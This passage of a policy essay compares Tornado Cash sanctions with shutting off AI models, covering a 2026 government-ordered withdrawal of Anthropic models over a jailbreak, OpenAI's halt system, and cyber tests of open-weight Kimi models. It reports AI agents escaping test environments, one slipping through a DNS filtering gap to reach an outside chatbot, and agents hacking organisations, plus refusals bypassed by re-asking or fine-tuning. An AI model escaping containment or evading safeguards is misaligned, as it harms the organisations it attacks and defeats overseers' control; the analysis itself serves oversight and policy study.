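Money does not appear to explain why some validators kept accepting these blocks, since blocks with Tornado Cash transactions paid 15% to 23% less in fees. *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025), by two of the researchers, concludes that large validators valued censorship resistance for its own sake. Some probably did, but a validator that always took the best offer, without checking who built the block, would also have ended up with some of these blocks. Other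 validators were outside the United States or believed that approving a block did not violate the sanctions. For these reasons, Brownworth and colleagues describe their results as a measure of cooperation rather than legal compliance.

### Reducing use and preventing it

The sanctions had real effects on laundering, where harm grows roughly with the amount of money that gets through. A 72% cut in use is worthwhile if it cuts harm by a similar proportion. Some harms from AI also grow with use. If fewer people can conveniently run a model that writes scam messages, there will probably be fewer victims, even if some scammers carry on. Pressure on the sites that host AI models might help, as the loss of the Tornado Cash website did.

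Such pressure would help much less where one misuse is enough to cause the harm. In the earlier example, 100,000 people hold a dangerous model, and the chance of at least one misuse among them in a year is 63%. If pressure removes 72% of the holders at random, that chance falls to 24%, but the chance over ten years is still about 94%.

Even this is optimistic, because the people who gave up the model would not be a random sample of its holders. Sanctions most affect people who intend to obey the law, and Almeida had more to fear from the Treasury than the Lazarus Group did. The analytics firm Elliptic reported in March 2024 that the group was sending stolen ether through Tornado Cash again. It had been using another mixer, Sinbad, which had operators and servers that made it possible for the authorities to seize it a few months earlier. If the holders who drop out are mostly people who would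 never have misused the model, the number of holders can fall by 72% with almost no change in the risk.

A model is also harder than a mixer to weaken by driving away its users. Each person who left Tornado Cash made those who stayed slightly easier to trace, but a copy of a model works just as well when nobody else has one. A mixer's users also usually need to turn their cryptocurrency into ordinary money at some point, which gives exchanges a chance to stop them. Someone who runs a model on their own computer doesn't need to deal with any intermediary once they have it.

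An AI agent could create a smart contract that keeps running after the agent is switched off. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, imagine an agent that is told to increase its holdings and sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, which would go on taking money from new victims. They see exchanges and other services that convert cryptocurrency to ordinary money as the main places left to exert control, though an agent could look for exchanges with weak checks. They suggest research into kill switches for contracts that agents create. Such a switch would have to be built in from the start, because it could not be added later to an unchangeable contract like the Tornado Cash pools.

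### The case for programs nobody can block

Civil-liberties advocates would not count the whole fall in use as a success, because part of it was people like Almeida losing their privacy. Coin Center, a group that campaigns for the freedom to use cryptocurrency, argues for privacy closer to that of cash. Blockchain transactions are public, unlike a bank's records of its customers' spending, and in *Treasury's GENIUS Report Is Encouraging* the group warns that linking real identities to complete transaction histories would make everything permanently traceable.

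The Treasury has moved some way towards this view. Its March 2026 *Report to Congress from the Secretary of the Treasury on Innovative Technologies* accepted that lawful users may want mixers for financial privacy, as Stocktwits describes in *US Treasury Softens Stance On Crypto Mixers, Citing Legitimate Privacy Needs*. The Treasury still regards mixers as a laundering risk, with reason, since the report estimates that North Korea stole at least $2.8 billion in digital assets between January 2024 and September 2025.

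The methods that worked against Tornado Cash would also work against dissidents. A government trying to cut off an opposition movement's donations could pressure the same websites, exchanges and block builders. The builders of 89% of Ethereum's blocks changed their policy within weeks of one American judge's ruling. Anyone who worries about authoritarian governments has reason to be alarmed by that, and to be glad that a few builders held out.

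This reply applies only partly to AI. A person living under censorship can run an open-weight model at home and ask about banned history or how to organise a strike, with no company keeping a log. That requires a private and reasonably knowledgeable model, which open models have been for some time, but not one that can help design a pathogen. The case for uncensorable AI is therefore strongest for models that pose little danger of severe harm, and it weakens as new models add dangerous abilities that dissidents don't need.

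## The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government sent a letter to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and within five hours the company cut off its two most advanced models for every customer. Both were closed models, so Anthropic only had to stop its servers from answering requests. Tornado Cash, by contrast, kept running through two and a half years of American sanctions. Anthropic's withdrawal showed how quickly access to a model can be cut off when one company controls it, but the government's reason for using that control looks weak.

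### The order and the repair

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model, which is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards against this use. Mythos has fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems.

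The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time and used export controls, the rules on what American companies may supply to foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, and gave no specific details of the security concern. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that the ban extended to citizens of allied countries and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it cut off Americans too. The programmer Willison (2026), whose computer was sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, got his last reply shortly before 10pm, and then an error message suggesting Opus 4.8, an older Claude model that the order did not cover.

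Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. The jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. On this evidence, the marginal risk was close to zero.

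Anthropic is an interested party, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the government has not published the order. But Anthropic makes a specific claim and names rivals' models, so others with the Amazon report could check it. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

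Much of the dispute is about which kind of jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a particular behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviours. Anthropic argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so withdrawing models because of them would stop nearly all new releases. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Officials still had some reason to be nervous, because the model was three days old and its safeguards were all that kept the public from Mythos's hacking abilities. A government that waits for certainty will sometimes act too late, and if the Amazon technique had been a first step towards a universal jailbreak, acting within hours could have mattered a great deal.

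This argument supports a short suspension better than the long one that followed. By the evening of the letter, Anthropic had concluded that other models could do what the report described. The controls stayed in place for another 18 days. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

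Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised to expand the government's early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to warn it quickly about significant jailbreaks, and to give it computing power for testing and research.

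### What withdrawal could and could not reach

Anthropic could fix Fable for all its users at once because every request goes through servers it controls or supplies. The developer of an open-weight model could publish a similar classifier, but anyone who wanted to misuse the model could run it without the classifier. Central control also makes monitoring possible. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which helps it catch attackers but is a drawback for dissidents who don't want any company to have a log of their activity.

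The Commerce Department could not switch off Kimi K2.7, because a Chinese company runs it on its own servers. An attacker who lost access to Fable could have used Kimi for the tasks in the Amazon report, but Mythos's partners lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers could find them. Some American partners waited two weeks to get it back, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for others, including foreign ones. In this case, switching the models off probably hurt defenders more than attackers.

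The order would not have affected stolen weights either. A thief who had copied Fable's weights before 12 June could have kept running the model without the classifier or the monitoring. The value of central control therefore depends on the developer's security, and one theft can end it. Releasing the weights publicly has the same effect, though Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a release if they target the right chokepoints.

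### OpenAI's pause and its halt system

A company can also use such a switch on itself, including on models it has not released. OpenAI had a strong reason to build one after one of its agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. In early September the company told two members of Congress that it was building automated shutdown (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). At that point the system still relied on researchers and security engineers, who received an alert and paused the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

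On 20 September, an internal research model was working on a question in an environment that was supposed to keep it offline. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

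OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It abandoned that model's training run and planned a new one. It planned to resume work after validating its fixes and finishing further adversarial testing. It also delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar".

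By November OpenAI had a central system for stopping research models, in addition to the sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) that its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how the system connects to every job in which a research model produces output, including training and evaluation, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room goes down, the models stop too. Blockchain designers want the opposite, a network that keeps running when any part of it fails.

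The 35 seconds start when a person or an automated system decides to act. In the September incident, even if that decision had come as soon as the alert was acknowledged, the model would already have been running unchecked for up to 18 minutes. Control Room would have removed most of the two and a half hours that followed, but only better detection can shorten the initial delay. Eighteen minutes could be long enough for some agents to copy themselves or break into other systems.

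OpenAI's switch also does not stop other companies. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced an earlier, narrower pause in August, Anthropic replied that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. Yet Anthropic has admitted that its agents, too, escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up, so it faces the most pressure to resume when a competitor is close behind.

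### Dependence on a foreign switch

People who favour decentralisation can read the June order as confirming their main warning. One government department, without publishing its reasons, took a product away from people all over the world in an evening. Citizens of allied countries had no vote and no notice. Many governments had anticipated something like this. In February, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, described countries as hedging against the possibility that the United States would restrict access to AI or use their dependence as leverage. In a second piece in April, CNAS (2026) reported that countries increasingly saw open weights as the most practical way to avoid being locked in to one supplier.

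Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market under Article 93 of the AI Act, as Constantin notes. The Commission can use this power to keep an American model out of Europe, but not to keep one available there if Washington orders the developer to withdraw it. The power is also much less effective against open-weight models than closed ones, since Europeans who had already downloaded an open-weight model would still have it.

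Open weights protect users against a foreign government's order, though the leading open models come mostly from China. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns that adopting Chinese models uncritically would replace one dependency with another. The two dependencies differ, however, because a hospital that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it whatever Beijing decides, while a hospital using Fable 5 lost it overnight. The first hospital still depends on the developer for the next version, and on the model having no backdoor, which nobody currently knows how to detect reliably.

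A fallback doesn't have to be as capable as the model it replaces. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* predicts that countries will combine guaranteed access to foreign models with some capacity of their own, often cheaper models adapted to local languages. This seems sensible. In June, customers who lost Fable still had Opus 4.8 and competitors' products, so most could probably carry on working. If the order had covered every leading American model, they would have been far worse off, and a moderately capable open model would have kept essential services going without giving everyone Mythos's hacking abilities.

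The order may also have made future orders less effective. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits on frontier models could help Chinese rivals sell theirs abroad. The next order won't reach customers who have moved to models outside Washington's control, even if it is much better justified.

The order also raises the question of favouritism. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary and argues that the government's poor relations with Anthropic made it hard to tell a safety measure from an attempt to crush a company it disliked. Some later evidence suggests that the government was not simply targeting Anthropic. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI confirmed that government pressure had led it to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of organisations vetted by the federal government. However,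 this restricted a new release, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw models that people were already using. Officials who choose which organisations get a model first can also favour them over their competitors, even if they treat the AI companies alike.

The June order suggests that *q*, the yearly chance of capture or abuse in the earlier comparison of open and closed models, may not be very small if it counts doubtful uses of a shutdown power. The harm, though, was a tiny fraction of what a real capture could cause. The order let the Commerce Department stop people from using Mythos, but it did not let the department secretly run thousands of copies for its own purposes. Preventing that kind of secret use requires limits on who can command the model, and restricting who can turn it off will do little to help.

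### Checks that would leave the switch in place

American law already contains some limits, but they were not much help in June. The president's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models and expressly did not create a licensing requirement. Just Security argues that he could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress. Ten days later the administration used export law instead. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that export law is a strained fit. Users of a closed model receive its answers but never its weights, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has taken the view that potential access is not a release of technology. A Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

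Anthropic might therefore have had a good case in court. But an ordinary lawsuit would probably have been too slow to matter, since the ban lasted less than three weeks and the users of Tornado Cash waited 27 months for the appeals court to rule in their favour. A time limit would help more. When an American federal court issues an emergency order without hearing the other side, the order normally expires after 14 days unless the court extends it. Under the same limit, the Commerce Department could still have shut Fable down within hours, but it would have had to justify the ban to a judge by 26 June.

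Free-speech law offers another approach. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes that any licensing of weights should carry First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. Applied to AI, those rules would have made the government show why Fable was more dangerous than the models it left alone.

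Published reasons would make favouritism easier to detect. The administration reportedly finished its review framework in early August but did not release it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Outsiders cannot tell whether the government applies the rules equally without seeing them.

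Officials would have to keep some details secret, because publishing a jailbreak gives attackers instructions, but they could still publish the standard they used. Anthropic has proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack needs, and how easily others could find the technique. On Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score very low on the first criterion. Companies shouldn't write the standard for when the government can withdraw their products, but a public agency could adopt something similar. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

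Adding keyholders, people or bodies who must agree, would make abuse harder but could delay a justified shutdown. Control Room's 35 seconds would matter little if three institutions had to meet first. One option is to let a single body stop a model briefly but require others to agree before the stop continues. Those others could include a court or an allied government's testing institute, such as Britain's, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. Buterin has a more ambitious version, in which several keyholders control a pause on computing power itself.

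Private switches need checks as well. OpenAI declined to give the two members of Congress the logs from the July break-in, so they had to rely largely on the company's own account of how well it had responded. Requiring companies to give such logs to an outside investigator would not slow down an emergency stop, because the investigator would read them afterwards.

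## Kimi K3 and the release of weights that cannot be recalled

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it had never given out their weights. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights eleven days later, after which nobody could switch it off. By then, government testers in Britain and the United States had found that K3 could occasionally attack a whole simulated company network by itself, though it was well behind the best American models. K3 alone probably added only modest risk. But in December the British testers reported that a later Moonshot model, whose weights are also public, matched Mythos 5 in similar tests.

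### The release

K3 began as a service on Moonshot's servers. Within days, the company stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights let other companies serve customers that Moonshot could not. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a 1.56-terabyte download. He found seven companies already selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, most of them at the same price as Moonshot.

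Moonshot describes K3 as "open weight" rather than open source. Willison explains that the licence requires companies that sell access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if their revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months.

### What the testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3 while it was still available only as a service. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. The assessment relies mainly on two tests.

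ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model a known software flaw and measures how far the model gets toward a working attack. Its 41 flaws are all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The benchmark grades 16 capabilities, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains. The first is reaching the faulty code, and the last is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run whatever they like on the target. Models get credit for partial progress, so K3 could score 32% without ever reaching the last stage.

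The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

The table compares K3 with the leading American models and with Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which was the strongest open-weight model for hacking in June. The American average on ExploitBench comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

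| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average progress in The Last Ones, out of 32 steps | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models had done this before, and the two most reliable succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. With only ten attempts, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

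The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation was easier than a real attack in some ways. It had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a route through. A company with a competent security team might have noticed K3 long before the last step, though many small businesses have nobody monitoring their networks.

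K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do, but the public versions have those safeguards on. The table therefore overstates the American lead for an attacker with no special access, who could use nearly all of K3's capabilities but only some of the American models'.

### How far open models trail

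Also in July, AISI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched each open model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well, and measured the time between their releases.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws and breaking codes. The tasks ranged from problems for people with little security experience to problems for experts with ten years of it. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched a closed model released five months before it. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

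V4-Pro did worse on the network attack than its place in this estimate suggests. It fell behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking ability even when new. V4-Pro therefore lagged the frontier by more than seven months on long attacks, and the headline range describes the best open model better than open models in general. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

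The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts help if failures are partly due to chance, but not if the model always gets stuck at the same step. On a real network, each failed attempt also gives defenders another chance to detect the attack.

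In July it was unclear whether open models would match the big jump in hacking ability that closed models had made in April, but by December at least one had. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports results from three new simulated networks with stronger security measures. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) gives the details. K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the first network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference too small to mean much. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither could complete the hardest network, which two newer OpenAI models had already beaten. Each success with K3.1 Pro cost about $42, and the model did not refuse any requests.

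Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, and the June order barred all foreigners from using it. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of K3.1 Pro, which did as well on these tests, by 4 November. Anyone in the world would then be able to download a comparable model about five months after Mythos 5's release.

The lag is useful because defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers have an open model that finds the same ones. Five months is enough time to repair a well-maintained browser, but it may not be enough for a hospital with old equipment and one IT technician. Many defenders also don't have access to the best closed models. Developers could lengthen the window by giving new models to more defenders, and earlier. Defenders may need the extra time because, according to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models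 to reach today's closed frontier in 2027.

### Misuse so far

In the best-documented case, a hacker used models from DeepSeek, an open-weight developer, without needing a private copy. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in July that the Chinese-speaking hacker had connected DeepSeek to a program that let it act as an agent, and sent it instructions through the messaging app Telegram.

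In a session in May, the agent looked for servers running vulnerable versions of a program called Langflow. It found one, but the server's settings blocked the attack. The agent then searched for a better target by itself and chose n8n, a tool for automating office tasks. It sampled about 100 of the roughly 25,000 n8n systems in China and found three running vulnerable versions, but none had the unprotected web form that the attack required. The hacker had more success working by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. The agent also opened the hacker's files to the internet by mistake, which is how Unit 42 learned so much.

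The hacker used DeepSeek through the company's own service, so DeepSeek could have closed the account. OpenAI closed an account it linked to the campaign, after its models had refused some requests. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably pushed the hacker towards the most permissive model. But a ban from DeepSeek might not have achieved much, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and the hacker could have moved to another host.

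State-linked Chinese groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI, according to the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, cited in Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). The groups may also have had more staff or new orders, so this does not prove that AI caused the increase. TeamT5 could not always tell which model the groups used. It found that K3 was still too expensive for large campaigns, and that one group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's closed programming tool, as CybersecAsia reports.

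None of these reports describes a major attack using a private copy of K3. That is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker who runs a model locally leaves no record with any provider, as a security specialist points out in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). But victims notice serious damage, so a wave of disastrous attacks would probably be visible even if nobody could tell which model the attackers used.

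### What ends at release

A developer that keeps its weights private can monitor for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. Moonshot can still do all this on its own K3 service, but it can't do any of it to copies that people run on their own machines. Deleting K3 from Hugging Face would stop some new downloads, but existing copies would still work.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that users can remove trained refusals by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is often unnecessary, though. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's short tasks, and the testers got past these refusals by asking again.

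Moonshot gave up few working protections when it released K3's weights on 27 July, since K3's safeguards had not stopped the testers when the model ran only on approved servers. But it lost the ability to add protections later. If K3 had remained a closed service and criminals had started using it in August, Moonshot could have tightened its protections in response.

Because released weights cannot be recalled, even a developer that strongly favours open weights has a reason to delay publication. A company that first runs a model only on its own servers for six months can still publish the weights afterwards, and by then it will have evidence about how people misuse the model. Moonshot waited eleven days before publishing K3's weights, which was probably too short to learn much.

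### Hosts, hardware and export controls

K3 is so large that it needs expensive hardware. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the file takes twenty of them. The file already uses only about 4.5 bits per parameter, and compressing it much further would probably make the model worse. Most criminals will therefore need to rent hardware or pay a company that runs K3 for them.

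Those companies can check who their customers are, screen requests and close accounts, much as a closed developer can. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often the best placed to deal with misuse. The larger hosts also need Moonshot's agreement, and Moonshot could make monitoring a condition of it.

But an attacker needs only one careless host, much as users of Tornado Cash needed only a few willing block builders. A cloud company that rents out bare machines may also not know which model its customer is running. Hardware costs protect against misuse of today's largest models better than against misuse of next year's smaller ones. On short tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, although Opus was only five months older.

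Export controls are poorly suited to a file that anyone can download. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule on model weights excluded open-weight models, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains. Just Security argues that controls on open models would require developers to check who their users are, which would end open access and do little to prevent domestic misuse. Khawam, writing in Lawfare, thinks export controls need chokepoints. Large hosts and the chips they use are better candidates than copies of a file because they are easier to control.

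The debate in Washington has been as much about where models come from as about what they can do. According to Lawfare, some proposals would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described sanctions as "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. Driving Chinese models off American hosts could easily backfire, because attackers would move to hosts that American authorities cannot supervise. Requiring every host to watch for serious misuse, whichever country the model comes from, would make more sense. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also opposes bans but argues that developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks.

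China's government has the most direct power over Moonshot's next release. In October it proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict tools that find software flaws, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026). If the final rules cover general-purpose models with these skills, they could stop a release before any copies exist.

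### The case for releasing K3

Defenders of a release usually argue that its marginal risk is small. Attackers already had GLM-5.2 when K3 came out. K3 was better, but it still could not turn any of the 41 Chrome flaws into arbitrary code execution. Skilled hackers could do more by hand, as the DeepSeek case showed. If Moonshot had kept K3 closed, another developer would probably have published a similar model within months.

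Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that some sceptics also point out that GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed its launch. This is weak evidence about open weights, because GPT-5.5 is a closed model whose users OpenAI can monitor and ban.

The release also had benefits. Some of AISI's safety research and some defensive work need open weights. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate and contain the attack, according to *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026). Running an open model in-house keeps the details of a break-in away from outside companies. Moonshot says open models also help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

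Users also don't have to depend on any one supplier. This matters most to the many governments, universities and start-ups that, as Just Security points out, will never have the money to build a frontier model. Few of them could afford to run K3 themselves either, but seven companies offer it, so they could switch if one cut them off.

These benefits should be measured the same way as the risks, by counting only what K3 adds to the models already available. A defender who already had GLM-5.2 gained only K3's improvements over it.

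### When small increments add up

The marginal-risk argument compares each model with what is already available, and every release raises that baseline for the next one. If a regulator approved any release that raised the expected yearly harm by less than 10%, eight successive releases that each added 9% would all pass, and together they would nearly double the harm. Moonshot released K3's weights in July and K3.1 Pro's in November, and it is only one of several developers, so eight releases could happen quickly.

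A modest improvement in a model's reliability at each step can also greatly raise its chance of completing a long attack. If an attack has 32 independent steps and a model has a 93% chance of completing each one, it has about a 10% chance of finishing. Raising the chance per step to 98.7% raises the chance of finishing to 66%. Real steps differ in difficulty, but these two chances of finishing are close to the records of K3 and the best closed models, respectively, on The Last Ones.

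How much risk a release adds also depends on what counts as already available. Moonshot removed data about hacking from K3.1 Pro's training, a safeguard meant to last after release, and said it aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". K3.1 Pro met that standard because closed models could already do more. But Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to approved organisations, so most attackers could not use it. A fairer baseline is what attackers could already use, with whatever safeguards are in place. K3.1 Pro added much more risk against that baseline than against Moonshot's.

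The claim that someone else would soon publish a similar model has a related weakness, because every developer can make it. When it is true, holding back gains only a few months, but defenders need those months. It would help to compare new models with what was publicly available on a fixed date, perhaps a year earlier, as well as with the latest rival. This would show gradual growth in capability, though it could be unfair to a developer whose model adds nothing to what others have already published.

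### Patches and vaccines

Once Google fixes a flaw in Chrome, most copies of the browser update themselves, and attacks that depend on that flaw stop working on them. Fixes reach other software more slowly, and the agent in Unit 42's case found three vulnerable n8n systems even though a fixed version existed. Patching cannot recover stolen data or help a patient whose operation a hospital had to cancel. Still, each patch permanently removes one opportunity for attack, and a warning of four to seven months is enough time for many patches.

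Defenders have fewer advantages in biology. The first Covid-19 vaccines were developed faster than any before them, but the first authorisation in Britain still came nearly eleven months after the virus's genome was published. Defenders also can't prepare a vaccine while open models lag behind if they don't know which pathogen an attacker will choose. The same five-month lag therefore helps them much less in biology.

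*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that in the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed that their advanced closed models often showed more biological expertise than human experts. AISI warns against applying its estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones to anything except hacking, so the gap in biology may be larger or smaller. An attacker would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, which downloading a model does not provide. These obstacles make misuse less likely, but they would not limit the harm once a contagious pathogen was spreading.

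Publishing a model like K3 can be a reasonable gamble when the risk is hacking, provided that defenders use the lag well. It would be much harder to justify for a model that could help someone cause a pandemic, because a single user's success could be enough. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) proposes controlling specific dangerous capabilities instead of whole models. In biology, developers would test for those capabilities and, if possible, remove them before publishing a model. The British and American assessment of K3 covered only hacking.

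## Tests of safeguards built to survive release

Moonshot had to build any protections into Kimi K3's weights before releasing them, because it could not add any afterwards. In August 2025 two teams published attempts to establish an open model's safety before release. OpenAI tested how dangerous a skilled attacker could make its model gpt-oss. EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, and the UK's AI Security Institute trained models on data that contained almost nothing about hazardous biology.

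OpenAI's method produced a useful result for one model at one point in time. The second approach worked surprisingly well on small models, but it seems easy for anyone with the right data to reverse, and it does little to restrain a model that can look things up.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refuses harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this measures the released version, which attackers can change. The OpenAI team instead asked how capable an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then trained the model for misuse themselves and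 kept the resulting model private.

They compared the worst version of gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below the "High" level in its own safety framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the worst version of gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it was presumably below High too. They also compared it with open models such as DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3, to see how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already download.

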